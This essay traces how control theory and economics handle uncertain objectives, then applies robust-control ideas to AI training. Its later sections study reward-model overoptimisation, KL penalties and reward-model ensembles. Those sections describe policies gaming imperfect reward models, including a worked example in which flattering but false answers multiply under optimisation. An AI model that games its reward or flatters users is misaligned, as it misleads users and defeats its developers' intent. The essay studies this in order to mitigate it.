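*On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report written for NASA at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, studies how people steer vehicles by hand. Obermayer and Muckler begin by objecting that optimal control starts from a "performance index", the name engineers then used for the objective, but optimal performance is very hard to define. In 1963 Kalman and a colleague had published a computer program that calculated the best control law once the user supplied the weights in the index. Designers therefore tried different weights until the result looked good. Obermayer and Muckler quote Reynolds and Rynaski, who applied the theory to aerospace vehicles in 1963: "The real criterion of performance is judgment applied during the 'cut-and-try' procedure."

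A simplified ship with no water resistance shows what a trial involves. The rudder angle sets how fast the rate of turn changes, and the objective is the squared heading error plus ρ times the squared rudder angle. With ρ = 1, the best rule starts with one degree of rudder for each degree off course and brings the bow back to its heading after 3.3 units of time. With ρ = 16, it starts with a quarter of a degree and takes 6.7 units. A designer who finds the first too rough on the steering gear and the second too slow might settle on ρ = 4, which gives half a degree and 4.7 units. The designer never learns how much heading error the owner would accept to save a degree of rudder.

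This procedure helps with doubt about the objective because people can often recognise good steering without being able to write a formula for it, and a bad choice of weights does no harm in a simulation. But the simulated ship behaves exactly as the model predicts, so the procedure misses the thin stability margins that Rosenbrock and McMorran warned about in 1971. It also depends on somebody looking at the response before the ship sails.

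Obermayer and Muckler also objected that the index has to be a single number, which poorly suits the many qualities people use to describe good performance. They concluded that the choice of index is "arbitrary and subjective", and that it may be pointless to work hard at finding the control law that is best in one narrow sense.

Seven years later, Athans told economists much the same about how designers choose weights. They rely on experience and on simulation runs with trial values, and there is "no universal agreement" on the method. He could give only the direction of each weight's effect. A larger weight on deviations makes the controller act harder and correct them sooner, and a larger weight on the control does the opposite.

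He also defended squaring the deviations as a way to keep a linear model accurate, not as a description of what anyone wants. In his procedure, the designer works out an ideal path for the plant, using an objective that need not be quadratic, and then uses a linear model to describe small deviations from that path. Suppose a deviation x becomes 0.9x + u + 0.1x² in the next period, and the linear model drops the last term. Increasing the deviation from 0.1 to 1 then increases the dropped term a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1. Penalising squared deviations keeps the dropped terms small, and so keeps the linear model "as honest as possible". The weights should then reflect how large the dropped terms could be.

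On this reading, Q and R describe the errors of the linear model, and the designer has put doubt about the model into the objective. Doyle described a similar trade when he remarked that H-infinity designers compromised on performance to get a single norm. But this defence leaves open where the objective for the ideal path comes from. Athans mentions a method that takes Q and R from the second derivatives of the ideal-path problem, but the designer still has to supply that problem's objective, and the resulting weights may not have the signs that guarantee a solution.

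Honeywell tried to make the choice of the weights Q and R less arbitrary. From 1974 the US Navy paid a team there, which later included Doyle, Stein and Safonov, to close the gap between optimal control theory and practical design. Their final report, *Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979), lists the unclear choice of these weights among the theory's weaknesses. To fix this, the team started from the behaviour that practising engineers already knew how to specify and worked back to the weights that produce it.

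For a single control, they write the objective as r² + ρu², where r is a weighted sum of the state variables. As ρ gets smaller, some of the loop's decay rates settle at values that depend only on the weights in r, and the others grow without limit. Suppose the designer of the simplified ship wants heading errors to die away at about 10 per cent per unit of time. The right choice is

r = 0.1 × heading error + rate of turn.

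With ρ = 1, the loop's two decay rates are 0.1005 and 0.995, so the slower one is almost exactly what the designer asked for. This happens because the sum r is zero when the bow swings back at a tenth of the heading error per unit of time, so the objective penalises any other way of returning to course. The weights now encode a response the designer had already chosen rather than what the owner cares about. Harvey and colleagues tried the rules on a jet engine and a flight control system, and extended them to plants with several controls.

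### The objective behind a given controller

In 1964 Kalman reversed the usual problem by taking the controller as given and asking which cost functions, if any, make it optimal.

Without some limit on the costs, the question is trivial, because the cost (u + Kx)² makes u = −Kx optimal for any K, even one that leaves the plant unstable. Kalman therefore allowed only quadratic costs on the state and the control, for a linear plant with one control and a fully measured state. As Obermayer and Muckler summarise his answer, a control law is optimal for some such cost exactly when feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components. For a loop response L, this means |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency. Optimal full-state control gets its stability margins from this inequality, and any stable loop that satisfies it is optimal for some such cost.

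The one-state plant from the H-infinity game, dx/dt = x + u, shows how to find the cost. Under the rule u = −Kx, with the cost qx² + u², the Riccati equation gives

q = K(K − 2).

Any K above 1 stabilises the plant. But a K between 1 and 2 is optimal only if q is negative, which would reward deviations, so no sensible quadratic cost makes it optimal. The ordinary gain of 2.41 corresponds to q = 1.

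Kalman's answer depends on the decision to use squares in the cost function. Brockett, in *Optimal Linear Systems with Polynomial Performance Measures*, replaced u² with higher even powers of u and asked which linear controllers are then optimal. With the cost function qx⁴ + u⁴, the same plant gives q = K³(3K − 4).

| Gain K | Weight on x², if the cost adds u² | Weight on x⁴, if the cost adds u⁴ |
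|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None possible | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 2.41 | 1 | 46 |
| 4.45 | 10.9 | 820 |

An observer who knows that the gain is exactly 2.41 cannot tell whether the designer was minimising x² + u² or 46x⁴ + u⁴, even though the second objective gives almost no weight to small deviations and penalises large ones heavily. A gain of 1.5 fails Kalman's test but passes the equivalent test for fourth-power objectives.

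Brockett states the general rule as a circle that L must avoid. For squares, the circle's diameter runs from −2 to 0, which is equivalent to Kalman's condition. For fourth powers it runs only from −4/3 to 0, and it keeps shrinking as the power rises. With more than one state, avoiding the smaller circle is necessary but no longer sufficient. Most of these higher-power costs also require a nonlinear controller.

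Obermayer and Muckler used Kalman's problem to find out what a human pilot is trying to achieve. They took published models of people keeping a moving mark on target, treated each as a control law, and calculated the weights for which it would be optimal. In the simplest case the person's response has a gain K and a decay rate a, and the weight on squared error, relative to a weight of 1 on control effort, is K(K + 2a). If someone kept the same objective while the task changed, this weight would stay the same, so a large K would hardly change. Elkind and Forgie had observed a roughly constant gain in 1959, for one family of tracking tasks.

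The other results were discouraging. The calculated weights showed little consistency, and some were negative. In one data set, all eight cases gave at least one negative weight, as if the person wanted some kind of error to grow. Obermayer and Muckler suggest that the person may have been minimising something other than a sum of squares, or responding to quantities that the fitted model left out. When they added such a quantity in one case, the negative weight disappeared. They had also ignored the person's reaction delay, because the theory could not handle it.

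Their calculation had more possible weights than equations, so to get one answer per person they set the weight on control to 1 and ruled out weights on products of different errors. They also blame the experiments, in which subjects were told vaguely to keep the error small but not how to trade error against effort. The experimenters had also left the objective to the subjects, each of whom may have been doing a different task.

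### Tastes that nobody argues over

Economists study people whose objectives they did not choose, so they could not adjust the weights until the result looked right. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977), argued for holding tastes fixed. Most economists, they wrote, took the maxim as advice to stop arguing once a dispute comes down to tastes. Stigler and Becker preferred to read it as a claim that tastes hardly change and hardly differ between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which there is no point in arguing about because they will still be there next year.

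Stigler and Becker's best argument is that a change in tastes can explain any change in behaviour, so an economist who accepts it as an explanation stops looking for others. Explanations based on prices and incomes are more constrained. Demand must fall when a price rises, for example, so a price explanation can turn out to be wrong. They therefore treat assumptions about changing tastes as a "convenient crutch" for analysts who are stuck.

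Stigler and Becker's first example is music, which people want more of as they hear more good music. To explain this without a change of taste, they suppose that people want appreciation, which they produce from their own time and skill, and that listening builds the skill. If a practised listener gets twice as much appreciation from an hour, the price of appreciation in hours halves. If demand is elastic, so that a 1 per cent fall in price raises the amount wanted by 1.5 per cent, appreciation rises 2.8-fold and the hours spent rise by 41 per cent. If demand is inelastic, so that the same fall raises the amount wanted by 0.5 per cent, the hours fall by 29 per cent.

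For heroin the argument is reversed, because past use reduces the euphoria from each dose. If each dose produces half as much euphoria, the price of euphoria doubles, and heroin use grows by 41 per cent if the elasticity of demand for euphoria is 0.5 but falls by 29 per cent if it is 1.5. Growing use therefore implies inelastic demand in a harmful addiction and elastic demand in a beneficial one. Stigler and Becker conclude that a tax on a harmful addiction mostly takes money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficial one mostly reduces its use. The claim that heroin changes people's tastes does not imply either prediction.

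They admit that nobody can prove the hypothesis directly, and that it is easy to list behaviour it has not explained. The hypothesis is strong as a rule for research but weaker as a statement of fact about people, especially its claim that everyone has the same tastes. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), a field experiment that borrows their title and framework, measured people's confidence and their attitudes to risk and competition, and found considerable differences between individuals.

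Stigler and Becker's rule keeps economists from explaining behaviour by a change in tastes, or by a difference in tastes between two groups. It also has a side effect they do not discuss, which is that if tastes are fixed and the same for everyone, a person in an economic model has no reason to wonder what their own tastes are. *Preference Discovery*, a 2018 working paper, points out that economists implicitly assume both that preferences are stable and that people know their own. These are separate assumptions, since someone could have the same tastes all their life without knowing what they are.

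### What stays fixed when policy changes

A year earlier, Lucas had made fixed tastes look necessary as well as tidy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, he attacked the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Economists estimated these models from past behaviour and used them to simulate a new policy, as though people would keep following the same rules. But the rules people follow are their best responses to the conditions they expect, and a new policy changes those conditions.

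His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that high inflation tends to accompany high output. A seller who sees the price of his own product rise cannot tell whether his customers want more of it or whether all prices are rising. Only the first is a reason to produce more. If the variance of prices in one market relative to others is τ², and the variance of the general price level around its expected value is σ², the seller's best guess attributes to his own market a share

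s = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any unexpected rise. Output then goes up by s times k for each point of unexpected inflation, where k measures how willing and able sellers are to produce today instead of tomorrow.

Let k and τ² be 1. If the general price level varies little (σ² = 0.25), then s is 0.8 and a point of surprise inflation raises output by 0.8. An official might see this in the data, take it for a stable trade-off, and start using inflation to raise output. If the variance rises to 9, s falls to 0.1 and the trade-off almost disappears. Steadily higher inflation doesn't raise output, because sellers come to expect it.

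Lucas made the same point about a tax credit for business investment. The usual forecasts treated every change in the credit as permanent, but firms hurry to use a credit they expect to end. By his formula, a frequent but always temporary credit could raise investment about seven times as much as a permanent one. A credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one would still raise it about 4.5 times as much.

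Policy changes the slope sk of the Phillips curve but not k, which depends on technology, such as how well goods keep in storage, and on people's willingness to work more now and less later. Lucas expects k to be reasonably stable over time and across economies at a similar level of development. After his paper, economists tried to build models from such parameters of taste and technology, because a meaningful comparison of two policies requires something that stays the same under both.

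The argument is stronger for tastes than for technology. If a new kind of storage changes k, the economist can measure the change and carry on. If a policy changed people's tastes, the economist could still forecast their behaviour, but would have to decide whether to judge the policy by their old tastes or their new ones, a choice that holding tastes fixed avoids.

Lucas also avoided the policymaker's objective. He writes that an economist may sometimes calculate the average of a hypothetical "social objective function", but more often wants to know how the economy would behave under each policy. An economist who reports the inflation and unemployment that each rule would produce does not need to know which combination is best. Ministers can then compare the results and choose, as the engineer does with trial runs.

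Lucas's critique rules out treating past behaviour as fixed and, in practice, rules out tastes that respond to policy. It doesn't require economists to know the size of a taste parameter k, so they can be sure that k is constant and still be unsure whether it is 0.5 or 2.

### A central bank unsure of its own weights

That gap became important when economists began to derive the central bank's objective from the same parameters. In the older models, including Ball's, the modeller chose the weights on inflation and output. In the newer ones, the central bank maximises the welfare of the model's households, and the weights follow from the households' tastes and how firms set prices, so a bank that is unsure of those parameters is also unsure of its own loss function.

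Kimura and Kurozumi (2003), in *Optimal Monetary Policy in a Micro-founded Model with Parameter Uncertainty*, worked this out at the Bank of Japan, and the journal version followed in 2007. In their model only some firms can change their prices in any period. Of these, a fraction λ calculate the best price, and the rest follow a rule of thumb based on recent prices. The bank's loss adds up squared inflation, the squared output gap, the squared interest rate and the squared change in inflation. The weight on the last item, relative to inflation itself, is

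(1 − λ) / (αλ),

where α is the chance that a firm cannot change its price this period. Estimates of λ vary greatly between studies.

Suppose α is 0.75 and λ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The weight is then either 0.15 or 1.33, with an average of 0.74. By the mean-reward result, only this average matters to a bank that learns nothing more. A bank that used the average λ, 0.7, would get a weight of 0.57. The average weight is 30 per cent higher because the formula is curved, so doubt about how firms set prices gives the bank more reason to keep inflation steady.

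The same λ also determines how long inflation persists after a shock, so the bank cannot average its objective and its model separately. The owner faced the same problem because the machine's earnings and its chance of survival depended on the same unknown.

Kimura and Kurozumi find that when the bank is unsure of the parameters, it should respond to shocks more aggressively than if it knew them, the opposite of Brainard's advice. One reason is that inflation becomes harder to predict the further it is from its target. The other is that the weights in the bank's loss function depend on the same parameters. Brainard's followers had assumed a fixed loss function with known weights, which Kimura and Kurozumi call "highly misleading" for a bank that is unsure of those parameters. Kurozumi (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Parameter Uncertainty in a Simple Microfounded Model*, later looked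 for the conditions under which the more aggressive response is right.

*Welfare-Maximizing Monetary Policy Under Parameter Uncertainty* applies the idea to an estimated model of the American economy. The best simple interest-rate rule responds less to the output gap and more to inflation than it would if the parameters were known. Some of that caution about output arises because the central bank is also unsure what level of output is normal.

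In all these papers the bank is certain that it wants households to be as well off as possible, but it is unsure of facts about households and firms that data on prices and spending can help to settle. This is doubt about the objective in the mathematical sense, because the loss function contains unknown numbers, but economists can reduce it in the same way as doubt about the model.

### Whose objective is in doubt

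In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, the American organisation scholar James March (1978) described rational choice as two guesses, one about uncertain future consequences and the other about uncertain future preferences. Two decades of research on how people actually choose had led theorists to revise their treatment of the first guess, under the name "bounded rationality". Research on the second had only recently begun.

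His account is accurate for a person's own future preferences, but engineers and economists had mathematically formalised doubt about other people's objectives well before that. Kalman posed his inverse problem in 1964, and Obermayer and Muckler applied it to pilots a year later. In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi published a theory of games in which players do not know one another's payoffs.

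Harsanyi found a way around an endless chain of beliefs. If Ann does not know what Bob wants, she has to guess. Bob's choice depends on what he thinks her guess is, so she has to guess that too, and so on. Harsanyi instead imagined that chance first draws a "type" for each player, which includes what that player wants. Everyone knows the odds of each type, but each player sees only their own type.

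Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market. It gains 2 if the established firm shares the market and loses 1 if the established firm starts a price war. Most established firms would rather share, but a fraction p prefer to fight. The expected gain from entering is 2 − 3p, so the newcomer enters if p is below two thirds. Only the newcomer is in doubt, because the established firm knows its own type. Harsanyi's framework can also include players who are unsure of their own payoffs. If no player has any information about the unknown part of a payoff, however, each can replace it with its average, for the same reason that only the mean reward matters in a Markov decision process.

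So doubt about other people's objectives was formalised before engineers began developing robust control in the mid-1970s. That order makes sense because a rival's or a pilot's objective is a fact about the world outside the decision maker. Their behaviour is evidence about it, though the evidence may fit several objectives, as in the table of gains.

Doubt about one's own future objective came next, with March's second guess and, a year later, Kreps's theorem on preference for flexibility. Here too the decision maker can expect evidence, because a diner will know tomorrow whether she wants fish. *Preference Discovery* studies how a person learns her own tastes by trying things, as distinct from learning about the circumstances, such as what a dish contains. Economists disagreed about how much there is to learn. Tibor Scitovsky argued in 1976 that people are bad at predicting what they will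 enjoy, and Becker argued the opposite twenty years later.

The remaining case is a controller that is unsure now which function it should optimise. Silver's uncertain rewards do not quite fit, because what a hockey concession will earn is a fact about the world. The first clear examples involved software that acts for a user, as in Boutilier's 2003 paper. From 2009, Kevin Regan and Boutilier studied Markov decision processes with known transition probabilities but rewards known only to lie within bounds. They assumed that a user may know what she likes without being able to give an exact value to every combination of state and action.

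They did not take the worst case over rewards directly. For each candidate reward function, they measured a policy's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that function, and chose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the one-step problem with b = 1, let the weight on effort, r, lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The regret of an action u is

(1 + r) (u − 1/(1 + r))².

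| Rule | Action u | Regret if r = 0 | Regret if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Worst case | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Smallest largest regret | 0.82 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Regret compares each loss with the best achievable one, so the action no longer depends only on the highest weight on effort, as it did under the worst-case rule. It also removes one of the two problems with units, because adding a constant to a candidate objective no longer has any effect. Rescaling a candidate still matters, and multiplying the one with r = 0.5 by ten moves the chosen action from 0.82 to 0.74. This sensitivity to scale matters less in Regan and Boutilier's setting, because all the candidates describe one user's rewards, and she can compare them on her own scale.

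The software can also ask her whether r is above or below 0.25. Either answer reduces the largest possible regret from 0.034 to at most 0.011. Regan and Boutilier's program keeps asking such questions until the remaining regret is small enough to accept, so it can choose a good action without learning r exactly.

Finding the policy with the best worst case over a set of rewards bounded by linear inequalities is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly, but the policy that minimises the largest regret is much harder to compute, and finding it becomes impractical for large processes.

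The guarantee also depends on the bounds the user gave. If the true r is 1, the best action is 0.5, and the chosen action of 0.82 does worse by 0.20, six times the supposed maximum. The software has no measurement that would reveal this. The user would have to see that the result is not what she wanted, as Reynolds and Rynaski did with their trial designs in 1963.

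## What AI research can take over from robust control

Control engineers left the objective to the ship's owner, and economists treated the household's tastes as given. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that several fields share this habit. Control theory minimises a cost and statistics a loss, while economics maximises a utility and AI a reward. In each case somebody supplies the function from outside, and the method treats it as complete and correct. Russell calls this the standard model and considers it unsafe for very capable machines, because people cannot write down everything they care about. The textbook methods fit his description, although Kalman, Harsanyi and Kreps had all studied doubt about somebody's objective by 1979.

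The fields resemble one another partly because AI borrowed from the others. Russell writes in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers settled on the idea of an agent that achieves its objectives as fully as it can, and adopted utility theory to define those objectives.

Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. "The Off-Switch Game", which he wrote with three other researchers, shows both why such a machine may accept correction and how it stops doing so once it is confident. Russell offers this kind of machine as a replacement for the standard model, but much of the older mathematics remains useful, and some of it applies directly to AI systems as long as the doubt is about the world.

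### Worst-case planning with uncertain transitions

Silver averaged over uncertain transition probabilities in 1963. Ten years later, Jay Satia and Roy Lave considered a decision maker who faces the worst case instead. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, turned the idea into a general theory of *robust Markov decision processes*. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set P(s,a) of possible transition probabilities. The value of a state then satisfies

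V(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s,a) of { R(s,a) + β Σ p(s′) V(s′) },

where R is the known reward, β the discount factor and s′ the next state. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which says that a state is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The minimum brings in an opponent who picks the most harmful probabilities in the set.

Suppose a machine earns 1 a year while it works, and β is 0.9. The owner's best estimate is that it survives each year with probability 0.9, but any figure from 0.8 to 1 fits the records. Servicing costs 0.3 a year and keeps the survival probability between 0.9 and 0.95.

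| Policy | Value at the middle of the range | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No servicing | 5.26 | 3.57 |
| Servicing every year | 4.18 | 3.68 |

An owner who trusts the estimates skips the servicing, and one who prepares for the worst pays for it.

To solve the equation, a computer starts with any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor β, as in the ordinary problem. The extra work is computing the minimum. If relative entropy limits the set, this takes a search over a single number, the θ of Hansen and Sargent's entropy formula. Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that robustness adds almost no computing time. In their path-planning example, the robust route had a much better worst-case travel time than the ordinary one, even with a crude guess of the amount of uncertainty.

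The method requires a condition economists call rectangularity, which means that the opponent's choice in one state must not restrict its choice in any other. Suppose a boat has to run two legs in opposite directions, and nobody knows which way the current flows. The boat completes a leg with probability 0.9 with the current and 0.6 against it. One leg always goes with the current and the other against it, so the chance of completing both is 0.54 whichever way the current flows. The robust equation lets the current hinder both legs, which gives 0.36. A planner using that figure would switch to another route with a known chance of 0.45, even though the first route is better whichever way the current flows. When H-infinity control lumps separate errors into one block, it also guards against cases that cannot occur.

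In 2013 Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed that, without the condition, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. A designer can sometimes restore the condition by redefining the states, for instance by adding the current's direction to the state, but then the planner has to act without seeing part of the state.

### Robust reinforcement learning

A program that learns by trial and error can also train against an opponent. In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots to move while a second network learned to push them off balance. The resulting controllers coped better than controllers trained without an opponent when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction of the ground. The opponent could only apply forces at points the researchers had chosen, much as the opponent in the H-infinity game can only choose the disturbance w.

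Laixi Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that the amount of data such training needs depends on how the designer measures distance between models. They assumed a simulator that can start from any state. Learning the worst-case policy never takes more samples than learning the ordinary one when distance is measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It can take far more with the chi-squared distance, which sums the squares of those differences, each divided by the original probability.

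Robust control methods transfer well to robotics because a robot's environment is what engineers call a plant, the physical system being controlled. The designer can therefore measure the model's error and size the uncertainty set to match.

Doubt about the reward is even easier to add if somebody knows an interval that contains the reward for each state and action. The opponent then picks the lower end of each interval, and the equation becomes an ordinary Bellman equation with those lower rewards. But nobody knows such intervals for the rewards that developers use to train language models.

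### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. They start with a *base policy*, a language model that has learned to imitate text and good answers. They show people pairs of its answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its answers score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model serves as the objective, and it is certainly wrong about some answers.

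In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

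They measured how far the policy had moved by its relative entropy from the base policy, which machine-learning researchers call *KL divergence*, and let d be its square root. In the simplest form of optimisation, *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The change in the gold score then closely follows

d (a − b d),

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance it has gone. The team settled on the formula using n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

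More data and larger reward models moved the peak higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent normal noise, optimising the proxy could never lower the gold score. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy would be a gain in the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the fall has another cause, such as errors that appear only in answers unlike those in the data.

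Three kinds of answer are enough to reproduce the curve. Suppose the base policy gives an ordinary answer 89.9 per cent of the time, a good one 10 per cent, and a flattering but false one 0.1 per cent. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, while their true values are 0, 1 and −2. Training maximises the average score minus λ times the relative entropy from the base policy, so a lower λ means stronger optimisation. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

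| λ | Relative entropy | Flattering answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 18% | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 4.17 | 58% | 1.56 | −0.77 |

The same problem occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the formula from reinforcement learning fitted well. Correcting for answer length did not help and may have made things worse.

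### The KL penalty as an adversary

Researchers first used the penalty λ to keep training stable. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that training with this penalty is also equivalent to optimising for the worst case over a set of rewards.

Let π₀(a) be the probability that the base policy gives answer a, π(a) the probability under the trained policy, and r(a) the reward model's score. Training maximises

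Σ π(a) r(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln[ π(a)/π₀(a) ].

Now remove the penalty and let an adversary subtract Δ(a) from each score, choosing any cuts that satisfy

Σ π₀(a) exp( Δ(a)/λ ) ≤ 1.

A negative cut raises the score. Because of the exponential, large cuts count heavily against the adversary, especially for answers that the base policy gives often, and the adversary has to offset each cut by raising some other score.

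To find the worst cuts, define q(a) = π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ). The constraint says that q adds up to at most 1, and Δ(a) equals λ ln[q(a)/π₀(a)]. The average cut that the policy suffers is then

Σ π(a) Δ(a) = λ Σ π(a) ln[ π(a)/π₀(a) ] − λ Σ π(a) ln[ π(a)/q(a) ].

The last sum cannot be negative, and it is zero only when q equals π. So the most the adversary can take away is λ times the relative entropy, which is the KL penalty. A developer who trains with this penalty therefore finds the policy with the best worst case over this set of rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues also write the constraint as a penalty on the adversary, who may make any cuts but loses λ times the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.

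In the example with λ = 0.5, the adversary changes the scores of the flattering, good and ordinary answers from 2, 1 and 0 to 0.26 each. Because the scores are then equal, the policy cannot improve by changing its mix of answers. The penalised score is also 0.26.

This is Hansen and Sargent's calculation with the roles exchanged, since here the policy is penalised for relative entropy and the opponent changes the rewards. A low λ therefore means that a developer trusts the reward model, whereas a low θ meant strong doubt.

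The adversary's budget may be too small for the real error, which in the example is 4 for the flattering answer. The same algebra gives a bound for errors of any size. If error(a) is the amount by which the reward model overrates answer a, then

average true value ≥ penalised score − λ ln Σ π₀(a) exp( error(a)/λ ).

At λ = 1 the bound is 0.164 − 0.052 = 0.11, just above the base policy's true value of 0.10, which proves that training helped. At λ = 0.5 the bound is 0.26 − 0.69 = −0.43, too low to show that training helped, although the policy still does well, with a true value of 0.37. A developer can use the formula to work out how much caution would be enough, but only if they already know the errors.

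The guarantee also does not mean that a penalty makes training more efficient. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the base policy without raising the gold score. In their experiments the penalty worked like early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

The set also depends on units, as every worst case over objectives does. Multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. Reward models do have a natural scale, because developers usually assume that people choose the answer with the higher reward with probability 1/(1 + exp(−difference)), so a difference of 1 means that 73 per cent prefer it. This solves part of the problem of comparing objectives, but the scale measures how many people agree, not how much the difference matters. A spelling mistake that leads 99 per cent of raters to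 prefer the other answer counts for 4.6, while a subtle medical error that leads 60 per cent to do so counts for 0.4.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and optimise the policy against the lowest score any of them gives. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), following Gao's design with open models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, most of their proxies had 44 million, and the policy had 1.4 billion. People disagree about which of two responses is better at least 25 per cent of the time, so the team flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs.

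Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The team compared three ways to combine the models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance among the scores.

In best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and about 75 per cent when they were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it completely. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance.

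Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human judgements and got less encouraging results. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On ordinary test data the 25 were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest models matched human judgements 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the models were used for optimisation, by picking the best of 16 answers, two with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time.

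On the summarising task, an ensemble that averaged five models with different starting points won 90 per cent of comparisons against the base policy, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble of five models with a shared starting point and 85.3 per cent for a single model. Taking the lowest score worked worse overall than the other rules for combining scores.

Some errors persisted with every ensemble. In the assistant task, about 8 per cent of the answers in the training data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since vague sentences are rarely false.

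An ensemble is a short list of candidate objectives and, like Carey's robot, it fails when the true objective is not on the list. Suppose each of five models has a one in ten chance of overrating a bad answer. If their mistakes are independent, all five overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. If the mistake comes from data they share, all five overrate it one time in ten, as a single model would. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, which is where optimisation takes the policy.

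Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles more varied or reduce the computation they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that share one network with several outputs, reward models made by averaging the parameters of several others, and networks that send each prompt to specialised parts. The methods that need less computation share most of a pretrained model, and this shared part made the errors in Google's ensembles alike.

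### Errors with heavy tails

The bound on true value contains the average of exp(error/λ) under the base policy. For some distributions of error, called *heavy-tailed*, this average is infinite however large λ is, so the bound never applies. Extreme values are rare in these distributions, but much more common than in a normal distribution.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty or limit can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, but their true value is no better than the base policy's.

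Suppose the reward overrates an answer by more than x points with probability 1/x². Answers overrated by a million points or more then come up once in a trillion. A policy that raises their frequency to 1 in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of average reward, while its relative entropy from the original policy is only about 0.00015. Its other answers are ordinary, so nearly every sample looks normal.

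When errors are normally distributed, rare, very large errors are an inefficient way for a policy to raise its average error. Shifting the whole distribution up by one standard deviation takes a relative entropy of 0.5, while getting the same average gain from rare ten-standard-deviation errors takes about 5. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes true value grow without limit.

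They then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 passages from a chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed in most cases. They also searched for the highest-scoring text they could find. If a policy used the best result in 1 per cent of its answers, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a relative entropy of 13. So the theorem describes a possible failure that these models did not show.

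The evidence is incomplete because the tests covered only two reward models, both from before 2025, and measured the distribution of reward, which is only a clue to the distribution of its error. The reassuring theorem also assumes that error and true value are independent, which by the paper's own account seems false in practice. Heavy-tailed errors do not guarantee the failure, since training may find a different policy, and capping the reward prevents the failure. A developer who rewards an agent with money earned or users gained, with no cap, has more reason to worry, because such quantities often have heavy tails.

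### How far to optimise

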